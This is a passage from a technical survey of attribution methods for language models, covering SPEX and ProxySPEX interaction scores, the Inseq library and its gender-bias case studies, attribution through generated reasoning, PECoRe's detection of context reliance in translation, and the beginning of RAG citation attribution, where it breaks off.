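Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, extended the analysis from about 20 inputs to about 1,000. In their example, "Her acting never fails to impress", a method that scores words separately credits "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although each is negative and only the combination is positive. SPEX looks for such combinations with a Fourier transform, which gives every set of words $T$ a coefficient:

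$$c_T = \operatorname{mean}_{S}\bigl[\,\sigma_T(S)\, f(S)\,\bigr]$$

The mean runs over all $2^n$ sets of words $S$, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are unmasked. The sign $\sigma_T(S)$ is +1 if $S$ contains an even number of the words in $T$, and −1 if it contains an odd number. For a pair of words, $c_T$ is a quarter of the average of $\delta_{ij}$ over all contexts. SPEX avoids calculating all $2^n$ coefficients by assuming that only a few are large and that those involve few words, usually no more than five. The search works as follows:

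1. Choose masks that combine the coefficients into groups, so that the model's outputs reveal the sum of each group.
2. Repeat with shifted masks. If a group has only one large coefficient, each shift either flips its sign or leaves it alone, depending on which words it involves. The pattern of flips identifies those words, and an error-correcting code makes it readable despite noise.
3. Use the coefficients found so far to update the other groups, and try again to identify theirs.

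Kang and colleagues tested how well the recovered coefficients predict the model's output on randomly masked texts. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods with one score per word. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that such annotations list items without specifying how they combine. The annotations confirm that SPEX found relevant sentences, but not that the model combined them in the way SPEX describes.

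The researchers also used SPEX to investigate why GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a modified trolley problem. In this version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. They found that the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model toward the wrong answer, which suggests that it was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

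SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a text with 100 features. ProxySPEX, by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), needs about a tenth as many. It assumes that when a large set of features has a strong interaction, its smaller subsets usually do too. The researchers found this pattern in 20 examples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning. On average, more than 80% of the subsets that leave out one feature were also among the strongest. ProxySPEX masks features at random, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the model's output, and calculates the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to describe the trees' predictions for a given input. Averaged over four datasets, ProxySPEX's predictions were about 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a linear model with one weight per feature.

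Some interactions don't fit this pattern. With the swapped baseline, two partner brackets produce outputs of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The pair then has a coefficient of ½, and each bracket alone has a coefficient of zero. Decision trees could miss this interaction because they choose one split at a time, and splitting on either bracket alone brings no improvement.

ProxySHAP (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*) also uses decision trees, but adds an optional correction for their errors. Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and graphs, ProxySHAP estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX and an older regression method, and it works with more than 1,000 features. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, because with more it can add more noise than it removes unless the number of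 model runs is very large.

On most of these datasets, accuracy means closeness to the exact index for a given way of removing features. An estimator can therefore be very accurate and still unfaithful to the model if the baseline is a bad choice, as the zero vector was for brackets. SPEX and ProxySPEX replace words with a mask token, and a random mask removes about half of the words. Either method may predict a model's output well on these masked texts but describe the model less well on the intact text being explained.

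## Inseq and the attribution of generated text

The measures described so far explain one prediction, such as the choice between "is" and "are". A model that translates a sentence makes a prediction for every token it writes, and each prediction needs its own attribution. The result is a matrix of scores $A_{ij}$, where $i$ is a generated token and $j$ an input token. Each generated token also becomes an input for the tokens after it, so the number of inputs grows at every step.

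The matrix below comes from *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a software library of that name. The translation model M2M-100 turned "The teacher loses her job" into the Dutch "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which means "The male teacher loses his job". Each row gives the attributions for one Dutch word.

| | The | teacher | loses | her | job | De | leraar | verliest | zijn |
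|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | | | |
| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | | | |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | | |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 | |
| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The rows add up to less than 1, presumably because the table leaves out special tokens. In the row for the mistaken "zijn" (his), "teacher" scores only 0.03, while "leraar" and "verliest" score 0.13 and 0.18. Sarti and colleagues suspect that the model leans toward masculine forms and that the masculine noun it had already written contributed to the error. But "her" has the highest score in that row, and the scores don't show whether it made "zijn" more or less likely.

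Inseq loses the direction of a token's effect when it merges scores. A gradient method gives one number for every entry of a token's vector. If the numbers for a token are 3 and −4, adding them gives −1, while taking the length of the vector they form gives 5. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, a copy of the project's release notes, Inseq switched from sums to lengths in version 0.3.3. It then divides by the total, so the scores for each generated token add up to 1. The developers cite evidence that lengths are more faithful for transformers. However, the merged scores can't be negative, and those from integrated gradients no longer add up to the change in the model's output.

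Many words also consist of several tokens. "Explanation" might become "Expl" and "anation", each with its own vector of scores. The word's score then depends on whether the vectors are added before or after taking their lengths. If the vectors are (0.3, −0.4) and (−0.3, 0.4), adding them and then taking the length gives 0, while taking their lengths and then adding those gives 1.

### Choosing what to explain

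A token's score also depends on which output the method tries to explain. Take "The manager went home because he was sick", an example from Inseq's documentation, and suppose that two of the words contribute to the logits of the next word as follows:

| | "he" | "she" | "it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "because" | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| "manager" | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2 |

If we explain the logit of "he", "because" is the more important word, since it introduces a new clause that could well start with a pronoun. If we explain the difference between the logits of "he" and "she", "because" scores 0 and "manager" scores 1. Explaining the difference is called contrastive attribution, which Yin and Neubig proposed for language models in 2022. It explains why the model preferred one token to a named alternative. With "it" as the alternative, "manager" scores 3.5, mostly because managers are people. Someone who wants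 to study gender bias therefore has to choose "she".

Some targets need no alternative. Liu and colleagues' Fisher Scope measures a token's effect on the whole distribution over next words, and their Temperature Scope measures its effect on how uncertain the model is.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, explain the whole response $r$ at once. Their score for the prompt token at position $\mu$ is

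$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid \text{prompt})}{P(r \mid \text{prompt with position } \mu \text{ unknown})}$$

They calculate the denominator by averaging the response's probability over all the tokens that could fill the gap, weighting each token by the probability the model assigns it in that context. If the response has a probability of 0.02 with the original token and 0.005 on average, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. This avoids unnatural replacements but has the same weakness as observational sampling. For example, in "Many keys are missing", "keys" would get little credit for a plural in the response.

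### What Inseq does

Sarti and colleagues built Inseq because most attribution software handled only classification. The library loads models from Hugging Face Transformers and takes most of its methods from Captum, a general attribution library for PyTorch models. The user chooses a model and a method and supplies a text. Inseq then generates the output, calculates the attribution scores for each step and displays them as a matrix.

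Inseq's attribution methods fall into three families. Gradient-based methods include integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The internals-based family started with raw attention weights. Perturbation-based methods include blank-out and LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. For gradient-based and perturbation-based methods, users can choose the target, such as a probability, a contrastive difference or a function they write.

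Users can also supply the output, in which case Inseq skips generation and attributes the given text as if the model had written it. This forced decoding lets users compare "he" with "she" when the model would write only one of them. However, Sarti and colleagues warn about texts that differ greatly from what the model would produce. The scores then describe how the model processes words it would almost never write, and we may learn little from them about its usual behaviour.

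In the Dutch example, replacing "leraar" with the gender-neutral "leerkracht" raised the probability of the correct pronoun, "haar" (her), to about 0.85, which was enough to correct the mistake. This is good evidence that the noun had influenced it. The attribution scores are harder to interpret, because the score for "her" fell by 0.10 even though "her" is the only English word in the sentence that marks the teacher as a woman.

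### Two case studies

Turkish has a gender-neutral pronoun, "o", which a translator into English usually has to render as "he", "she" or "it". Sarti and colleagues put 49 occupations into the sentence "O bir …" ("He/She is a …") and had a MarianMT model translate them. The model used "she" for only 5 of the 49 and never produced a gender-neutral form.

They then tested whether the model relies more on the occupation when it is gender-stereotyped. For each occupation, they compared the attribution score with how far women's share of the job was from 50% in US labour statistics. The relation was weak at best and depended on the method. Kendall's τ was 0.25 for gradients, 0.22 for gradient times input and 0.09 for integrated gradients, and only the first two were statistically significant.

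In a second test, Sarti and colleagues forced both "She" and "He" for every occupation and subtracted the results. The difference in the pronouns' probabilities had a τ of −0.44 with the share of women, so the model favoured "he" less in jobs with more women. This figure uses only the model's probabilities, which can be calculated without an attribution method, but they take it as support for contrastive approaches. The attribution scores for the occupations showed no relation to the share of women with either gradients (0.00) or gradient times input (−0.01).

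One possible reason is that the study subtracts one set of lengths from another instead of attributing the difference between the logits. Suppose "nurse" raises the logit of "she" by 1 and lowers that of "he" by 1. The attribution's length is 1 in both cases, so subtracting gives 0. Attributing the difference, as Yin and Neubig proposed, would give 2.

The other case study looks for where the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 recalls facts, such as the city that completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Meng and others had studied this in 2022 by corrupting the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", restoring the original activations at some positions and layers, and measuring how far the probability of "Paris" recovered. Apart from the last word in the final layers, restoring the last token of the subject in the intermediate layers had the largest effect.

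Sarti and colleagues replaced these many runs with one forward and one backward pass. They took the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" as the target and multiplied each layer's activations by their gradients. Averaged over 1,000 statements, the scores pointed to much the same places as the earlier experiment. They acknowledge that their method is only an approximation and lacks the causal guarantees of restoring activations. The match between averages also doesn't show that the scores are right for any particular statement.

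### Releases and other tools

Version 0.6.0 of Inseq added value zeroing and ReAGent, a method that replaces input tokens with plausible alternatives from another language model. It also added the attribute-context command, which identifies generated words that depend on supplied context. According to Inseq's *v0.6.0* release page, value zeroing needs only the last generation step, which saves a lot of computation. This works for decoders because earlier positions can't attend to later ones, so their vectors don't change as the text grows.

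piwheels' *inseq* page dates version 0.6.0 to 13 April 2024 and version 0.7.0 to 2 February 2026, a gap of almost 22 months. The latest version it lists is 0.7.1, from 6 March 2026. Gitpedia's *Inseq* page, an automatic copy of the repository's front page, records an update on 12 May 2026. The developers still maintain the library, but less actively than in its first 16 months, when they published six versions.

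The gap affected value zeroing in particular. A bug stopped the method from working with a faster implementation of attention that some models, such as Gemma, use by default. Inseq's changelog recorded a fix in 2024, but people who installed only the regular releases presumably had to wait for 0.7.0 or change a setting.

Other libraries overlap with Inseq but mostly serve different purposes:

| Tool | Main use |
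|---|---|
| Captum | Attribution for PyTorch models in general |
| ferret | Attribution for text classifiers, with tests of faithfulness |
| Ecco | Interactive displays of a model's internals |
| diagNNose | Contextual decomposition of LSTMs |
| NNsight | Reading and changing a model's internal activations |
| Interpreto | Attribution for classifiers and text generation, plus concepts learned from activations |

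Inseq's closest rival is *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which offers ten attribution methods and two measures of faithfulness. Sarti is one of its developers. In their comparison, Poché, Mullor and colleagues list Inseq as lacking support for classifiers, faithfulness measures, simple interactive displays, and control over whether scores apply to tokens, words or sentences. Inseq leaves out classifiers by design, but the criticism about faithfulness measures is fair. Inseq's developers wrote in its FAQ in 2024 that they had no plans to add any and hoped to connect the library to ferret, so users have to test the faithfulness of its scores elsewhere. The criticisms about displays and control seem overstated, because Inseq can merge token scores into scores for words or longer spans, and version 0.7.0 includes interactive visualizations, according to its title.

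Non-specialists find the matrix hard to use. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that uses Inseq for attribution and a second model to describe the results in words. Eighteen computer science students tried it and gave the attribution heatmap a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study. The written descriptions were also less accurate for attribution than for the application's other analyses. An automatic check confirmed 181 of 204 claims about the heatmaps (89%), compared with 96% of the claims about circuits. The check compared the descriptions with the heatmaps, so it doesn't show whether the heatmaps were right about the model.

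Long outputs make the matrix impractical. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 5,000-token response, the matrix has about 17.5 million scores. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours to explain a response of that length.

### Influence that passes through generated reasoning

Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which creates a further problem for attribution. Suppose a prompt says that Ann has 3 apples and buys 4 more. The model writes "3 + 4 = 7" and then answers "7". It may have copied the 7 from its reasoning, in which case an attribution of the answer token assigns most of the importance to the reasoning and little to the prompt. This correctly describes direct influence, but someone who wants to know which facts in the prompt led to the answer also needs to measure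 the indirect influence that passes through the reasoning.

Pan and colleagues measured the effect in Qwen3 8B by applying AttnLRP to its correct answers about facts scattered through a long text. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. When the model answered directly, 26% of the relevant input tokens scored in the top 10% of all input tokens, compared with under 10% when it reasoned first. This ranking excluded the generated tokens, so reasoning also made the scores less accurate at distinguishing relevant input tokens from irrelevant ones.

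Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, solve this with a token graph. Their method, CAGE, works with any attribution method that scores one generated token at a time:

1. Score all earlier tokens, both prompt and generated, for each generated token.
2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Put these shares in a matrix $A$, with one row per generated token and rows of zeros for the prompt.
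3. Multiply the shares along every path from the output back to the prompt, and add up the paths:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A\,(I - A)^{-1}$$

In the example, suppose the 7 in the reasoning draws half its score from "3" and half from "4", and the answer draws 0.9 from the 7 in the reasoning and 0.1 from "4". Direct attribution gives "3" a score of 0 and "4" a score of 0.1. CAGE gives "3" a score of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and "4" a score of 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55.

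CAGE resembles attention rollout and shares some of its problems. It keeps one number per link, so it doesn't record which information passed along the link. If a sentence of reasoning mentions both Ann and the total, and the answer uses only the total, the word "Ann" still receives credit. Because the shares always add up to 1, the prompt gets all the credit even when the answer comes partly from what the model learned in training. A word that made the answer less likely can't get a negative score. Walker and Ewetz chose these restrictions because negative scores made the sums along the paths unstable.

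They tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, scoring whole sentences. On mathematical problems with added irrelevant sentences, they measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that received a roughly equal share of the attribution. CAGE improved coverage by 40% on average and by up to 134%. Coverage mainly measures plausibility, since a model may well rely on one relevant sentence more than another, but the abstract presents the 40% as a gain in faithfulness. The largest gains came from methods with low initial scores, and coverage with integrated gradients on Qwen 3 8B stayed at 0.58. Tests that deleted the highest-scoring sentences provide better evidence. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main tables, with average gains of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the mathematical problems.

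CAGE needs a separate attribution for every generated token or sentence. FlashTrace, by Pan and colleagues, avoids this by treating a whole span of output as one target. It starts from ALTI's comparison between a contribution and the vector it helps to form, but first adds up the vectors in the span $S$. The transformed value vector $v_j$ of a source token is the same for every position that reads from it, so

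$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{i,j}$$

and the program needs to compute $v_j$ only once. FlashTrace first attributes the answer. It then uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights for a new target and attributes that target in turn. Each such step, or hop, takes about as much computation as a forward pass, and the method ran more than 130 times faster than existing ones.

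The speed has a drawback, because contributions can cancel when they are added up. If a prompt token contributes (1, 0) to one word of the span and (−1, 0) to another, FlashTrace finds no contribution. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, argues that FlashTrace can also miss evidence that passes through many steps, because it follows only a limited number of hops. Its own method, VTRACE, adds up all paths, as CAGE does.

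*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the response fixed and runs the model twice, once with the original prompt and once with an end-of-sequence token in place of every prompt token being explained. It then divides the change in the response's log-probability among those tokens. The method replaces gradients with ratios of actual changes, as DeepLIFT does, and adds a rule for attention, where weights and values change together. If an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value from 1 to 3, their product rises from 0.2 to 2.4. DeltaTrace credits the value with its change times the average weight, 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the weight with its change times the average value, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The two credits add up to the full change of 2.2.

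DeltaTrace's final scores can be negative and sum to the measured change, so users can total them for a sentence or passage. But the target is normally the whole response, including the reasoning, so a prompt word that led the model into a long digression gets credit for making the digression more likely, even if it had no bearing on the answer. DeltaTrace therefore explains why the model wrote the whole response, while CAGE is meant to explain how the prompt led to the answer.

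Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace and five other methods on 13 sets of retrieval and reasoning problems, using Qwen3-8B. On the six tasks that hide facts in a long text, DeltaTrace's top-ranked tokens included 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant evidence than FlashTrace's. In deletion tests, DeltaTrace had the best score on 10 of the 13 tasks. FlashTrace did better on the three tasks that asked for several separate facts. The deletion tests replace words with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses as its baseline, which probably gives it some advantage. DeltaTrace and FlashTrace took about the same time.

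The comparison also raises doubts about FlashTrace's extra hops. Information Flow Routes, a related method that measures only direct contributions, found more of the evidence than three-hop FlashTrace on three of the four tasks that require following a chain of variable assignments. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, it found all the supporting sentences in 85% of cases, against 75% for FlashTrace. AttnLRP, the method Pan and colleagues had used to demonstrate the problem, did so in 88%, slightly more than DeltaTrace's 85%. Liang and colleagues attributed the full response in that test, so AttnLRP may do much better when the target includes the reasoning as well as the answer.

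## Which translated words depend on earlier sentences

Many of the scores in an attribution matrix for a long translation are for words that can be translated from the current sentence alone. Someone checking the translation may only want to know which words earlier sentences affected. For example, the "they" in "Are they at the hotel?" is "elles" in French if the group is entirely feminine and "ils" otherwise. A translator can't tell which is right from the question alone, but if the previous sentence was "My sisters landed this morning", it has to be "elles".

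*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduces a procedure for such cases called PECoRe (Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance). It first finds the translated words that depend on the context, here the earlier sentences, and then finds the context words responsible. The result is a list of pairs, such as "sisters" and "elles". In most of the experiments, the context also includes the model's own French translation of the earlier sentences, so "elles" could be paired with "sœurs" instead.

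### Finding the context-sensitive words

Context-sensitive token identification, as the paper calls the first step, works as follows:

1. Translate the sentence with its context and keep the output, "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?".
2. Remove the context and make the model go through the same output again, recording its probabilities for the next word at every position.
3. Measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ at each position.
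4. Mark the words where the difference is unusually large.

One measure of the difference is the KL divergence, where $y$ runs over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{y} P_{\text{ctx}}(y)\, \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(y)}$$

Suppose that only two words can follow "Sont-":

| | "elles" | "ils" |
|---|---|---|
| With context | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Without context | 0.2 | 0.8 |

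The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 = 1.146. If the next word, "à", also has one alternative, and its probability is 0.95 with context and 0.93 without it, the divergence is only 0.003. PECoRe would therefore mark "elles" and not "à".

The second run has to use the same output as the first so that only the context differs. Otherwise, the model might write a different sentence. Without context, it would produce "Ils sont à l'hôtel?", which starts with the pronoun. Comparing the outputs by position would then match "Sont" with "Ils" and measure a difference in word order. Later words would also follow different beginnings, so we couldn't tell whether their probabilities changed because of the missing context or the different earlier words.

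However, the fixed output can itself carry information from the context. In one example, the model translated "goods" as the feminine "marchandises" without context and as the masculine "biens" with it, and "taxed" changed from "taxées" to "taxés" to agree with the noun. PECoRe marked "biens" but not "taxés", because "biens" already preceded it in both runs. The first step therefore finds words that depend on the context directly, but misses those that changed only because an earlier word did.

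Sarti and colleagues compared KL divergence with three other measures. Two are pointwise, meaning they use only the probability of the word the model actually wrote. The likelihood ratio is $P_{\text{ctx}}/(P_{\text{ctx}} + P_{\text{no-ctx}})$, or 0.82 for "elles". The other, P-CXMI, is the logarithm of $P_{\text{ctx}}/P_{\text{no-ctx}}$, or 1.50. (The paper prints P-CXMI with a minus sign, presumably by mistake, since that would rank "elles" below "à".) *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, by Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, had introduced a measure of how much translation models use context, and P-CXMI applies the same idea to single words. The third measure adds up the lengths of the gradients for the context tokens and divides by the total for all input tokens to estimate how much of the model's sensitivity is to the context.

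### Tracing a word to its cue

The second step, contextual cues imputation, applies contrastive attribution to each marked word. It scores each context token $c$ by the gradient norm $\lVert \nabla_c\, f \rVert$, where the target $f$ is either the difference $P_{\text{ctx}} - P_{\text{no-ctx}}$ for the word the model wrote, or the KL divergence. PECoRe selects the context tokens that score well above the average as cues.

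The first target is less contrastive than it looks. The context tokens are absent from the run without context, so changing their vectors can't affect $P_{\text{no-ctx}}$. That term has a gradient of zero, and what remains is the ordinary gradient of the probability of "elles". With KL divergence, the run without context does make a difference:

$$\nabla_c\, D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y \log\frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(y)}\; \nabla_c\, P_{\text{ctx}}(y)$$

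The weight on each word's gradient now depends on how much the context changed that word's probability. In the example, the weights are 1.50 for "elles" and −2.08 for "ils", so a context token that moves probability from "ils" to "elles" scores 3.58 per unit moved. Moving probability to "elles" from a third word, whose probability the context had not changed, would score only 1.50 per unit. This weighting seems to better address why the model wrote "elles" and not "ils".

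### Tests against human annotations

To test both steps, Sarti and colleagues needed translations in which people had marked the context-sensitive words and their cues. They found only one such collection, SCAT, which contains English film and television dialogue with French translations. It needed a lot of cleaning. For example, its automatic search for "it" and "they" had picked out the "it" inside "hit". Some cues were also in the same sentence as the pronoun, so the model didn't need earlier sentences. They kept 250 of the 1,000 test examples and called this set SCAT+.

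They added 400 handwritten examples from another collection, DiscEval-MT, and marked the cues themselves. Some test pronouns and others test ambiguous words. For example, "bow" in "Hand me that bow" should be translated as "arc" after a sentence about shooting and "ruban" after one about wrapping a present. Two annotators agreed on 97% of the cues for pronouns and 90% of those for ambiguous words.

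The models were two sizes of OpusMT, which translates between one pair of languages, and the larger mBART-50, which can translate into 50 languages. The researchers trained all three further on 242,000 English–French examples with up to four preceding sentences, then on 11,000 from SCAT. They then translated the test sentences with and without context. The results for the larger OpusMT model show how often it chose the right word:

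| Test set | Right before further training | Right after it | Right only with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAT+ | 16% | 83% | 58% |
| DiscEval-MT, pronouns | 41% | 68% | 31% |
| DiscEval-MT, ambiguous words | 31% | 38% | 10% |

In every test set, at least a quarter of the translations were right even without context. Sarti and colleagues attribute these to defaults, such as the masculine pronoun or the most common meaning of a word. For ambiguous words, defaults account for almost three quarters of the correct answers. A test that counted only correct translations would therefore greatly overestimate how much this model uses context.

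In the first step, KL divergence did as well as the pointwise measures or better. All the measures worked well on the examples that the model got right only with context, and less well on the full test sets. The choice of examples partly explains the good results. If the model stops producing the right word when the context is removed, that word's probability has almost certainly shifted, which the measures detect. But the test also shows that the annotated word tends to stand out from the rest of its sentence.

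The share of sensitivity falling on the context was a poor guide to which translated words depended on it. One likely reason is that a model can use the context for a word it would have chosen anyway. If an earlier sentence mentions a hotel, the gradients for "hôtel" may show sensitivity to that mention even though "hotel" in the current sentence is enough to determine the translation.

Some of the words scored as errors in the first step did depend on earlier sentences. French has a formal and an informal "you", and the measures often marked "vous" or "toi" where the earlier dialogue had set the level of formality. SCAT's annotators had looked only at gendered pronouns, so these words counted as mistakes. Sarti and colleagues reasonably treat their scores for this step as a lower bound.

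For the second step, Sarti and colleagues compared the two gradient methods with attention weights, either averaged over all heads or taken from the single head that agreed best with the annotations. They first supplied the annotated context-sensitive words, and in the first version of the paper they reported that the best single head was the most successful method in this test. They then ran the test end to end, using the words that KL divergence had found. Agreement fell, especially on pronouns, and it fell most for the best head.

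They suggest that the head had specialised in one phenomenon and failed on others. The way they chose it probably contributed too, because picking the best of many heads by their scores on the test data favours heads that suit those particular words, and some of that advantage disappears when the words change. The two gradient methods held up best, though their success varied a lot between examples.

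Sarti and colleagues also conclude that the usual evaluation, which starts from words chosen in advance, may overestimate how plausible a model's use of context is. But in any two-step procedure, errors in the first step add to those in the second. If KL divergence marks the wrong word, even a perfect attribution of that word won't match the annotated cue. The fall in agreement is therefore a fair estimate of how PECoRe performs in practice, but not clear evidence of how plausibly the models use context.

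### Errors in ordinary text

PECoRe doesn't need annotations to run, and its most interesting results come from unannotated Wikipedia passages. In one, a mob of market women forces the king and Madam Elizabeth to return to Paris. The next sentence begins "In a carriage, they traveled back to Paris". Without context, the larger OpusMT model used "ils", which is right for a man and a woman. With context, it incorrectly used "elles". PECoRe traced this choice to the market women, so the model had apparently taken "they" to refer to them.

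Another passage describes a sports tournament in which South Africa beats Zambia 26-00. Without context, mBART-50 wrote the score as "26". With context, it wrote "26:00", and PECoRe linked this to an earlier sentence in which the games start at 10:00. A researcher who tested only known grammatical phenomena would probably not look for this kind of error.

Several other mistakes came from the model's own earlier output. For example, it translated "reindeer" as "renards" (foxes) in one sentence and repeated the word in the next. Without context, it chose the correct "rennes" for the second sentence. Sarti (2026), in *From Insights to Impact*, a summary of the Groningen doctoral thesis, describes such failures as occasional overreliance on the translated context. The context also helped in some cases. The larger OpusMT model expanded the abbreviation CEP as a "European" council without context,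 but with context it expanded it as the electoral council named in the previous sentence.

The researchers selected these examples from the output, and the paper doesn't report how often context caused errors or how often PECoRe's explanations looked wrong. The examples show what the procedure can find, but not how reliable it is.

### Plausible cues and relative thresholds

The evidence for the two steps differs in kind. The first step removes the context and measures how the model's probabilities change, so a large KL divergence is a real effect of the context as a whole. The second step relies on gradients, and the evaluation checks only whether the cues this step finds match those that people marked. Sarti and colleagues acknowledge that such a match measures plausibility and doesn't imply faithfulness.

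Low agreement with the annotators can therefore have two causes. The model may use context in ways people would find odd, which PECoRe is meant to reveal, or the gradients may have picked the wrong cue. Replacing individual cues would help to tell the two apart. In the passage about Paris, "Madam Elizabeth" is also feminine and might have contributed to "elles". If changing the market women to market traders made the model return to "ils", we would have good reason to believe PECoRe's explanation. The paper reports no such tests.

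One example in the PECoRe paper suggests that the method's second step can miss a cue. Sarti and colleagues also ran PECoRe on Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and asked the model the age of a fictional church "built in 1877". Zephyr answered that the church was 143 years old. That is the difference between 1877 and 2020, so the model probably used the date. PECoRe linked the "1877" in the answer to the date in the context, but it linked "143" only to an instruction to answer in a few words.

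If the model writes "ils" purely by default, removing the context changes little, so the divergence measured in the first step is small. But the context can also support the default. Suppose "ils" has a probability of 0.70 without context and 0.99 with it. The model would write "ils" either way, though the context makes it much more certain. Sarti and colleagues consider examples that are right without context unlikely to show reliance on it, but cases like this seem to be exceptions. A related problem arises when the source text doesn't indicate gender. According to *What Triggers my Model?* (2025), translation models with no pronoun to rely on tend to choose a gender based on stereotypes and how often words occurred in training.

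The rule for marking words is a bigger weakness. PECoRe marks a word if its score is more than a set number of standard deviations above the average for that example. The tests against annotations used one standard deviation, and the Wikipedia examples used two. Because the threshold is relative, it ignores how large the scores are:

| Divergences in a ten-word sentence | Average | Threshold (two deviations) | Words marked |
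|---|---|---|---|
| Nine words at 0.001, one at 0.003 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 | 1 |
| Five words at 0, five at 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

PECoRe marks a word in the first sentence, where the context has almost no effect, but none in the second, where the context strongly affects half the words. The same rule selects the cues, so a word marked by mistake can easily receive a cue too, and the pair will look like any other. A fixed minimum for the divergence would prevent the first error, but someone would have to choose it for each model. For the tests against annotations, Sarti and colleagues also report a measure that doesn't depend on any one threshold, and they regard it as an upper bound on plausibility.

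### Translation by large language models

The models in the main experiments were small and trained specifically for translation. Later work studies general-purpose language models, which can take in a whole document. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) tests how well these models use context by altering it and by attributing the translation to it, the same two kinds of evidence that PECoRe combines.

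*Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey of translation with large language models, says a main obstacle to building context-aware systems is the lack of parallel texts at the level of whole documents. Evaluation also needs texts in which the context words that should help are marked, and these are rarer still. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024) offers a partial solution. It scores models by how much attribution falls on those words, and finds that marking them automatically gives results consistent with human annotation, despite some noise. *Which Tokens Need Context?* (2026) addresses the same question as PECoRe's first step but uses reference translations, measuring fertility (how many words a source word becomes in translation) and entropy (how uncertain the choice of word is). Sarti and colleagues had avoided reference translations because a model might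 not have written them itself.

PECoRe can also fail on models that reason before they translate. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) states in its title that such reasoning helps. Suppose a model first writes "'They' refers to the sisters, so the pronoun is feminine" and then translates. If PECoRe removes the earlier sentences but keeps the model's output fixed, the reasoning still determines the gender. The divergence at "elles" would then be close to zero, although the model could not have known the gender without the context. PECoRe might mark "sisters" in the reasoning, but a second attribution would have to connect that word to "elles".

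## Tracing answers to retrieved documents

Chatbots that answer questions often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt, and the model then writes its answer. The retrieved documents are context, like the earlier sentences in a translation, so we can again ask which words of the output depended on the context, and on which part of it. Users usually see only a citation, such as "[1]" at the end of a sentence.

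A citation can mean that a document supports a sentence or that it caused the model to write the sentence. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind of attribution corroborative and the second contributive. If a model misreads a document and writes something false as a result, the document caused the sentence but doesn't support it.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" and cite a document that names Berlin as the capital. The output would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or remembered it and then looked for a document that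 agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

### From token scores to citations

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adapted PECoRe's two steps to produce citations. Their method, MIRAGE, works as follows:

1. As in PECoRe, mark the answer tokens where the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the documents reaches a threshold.
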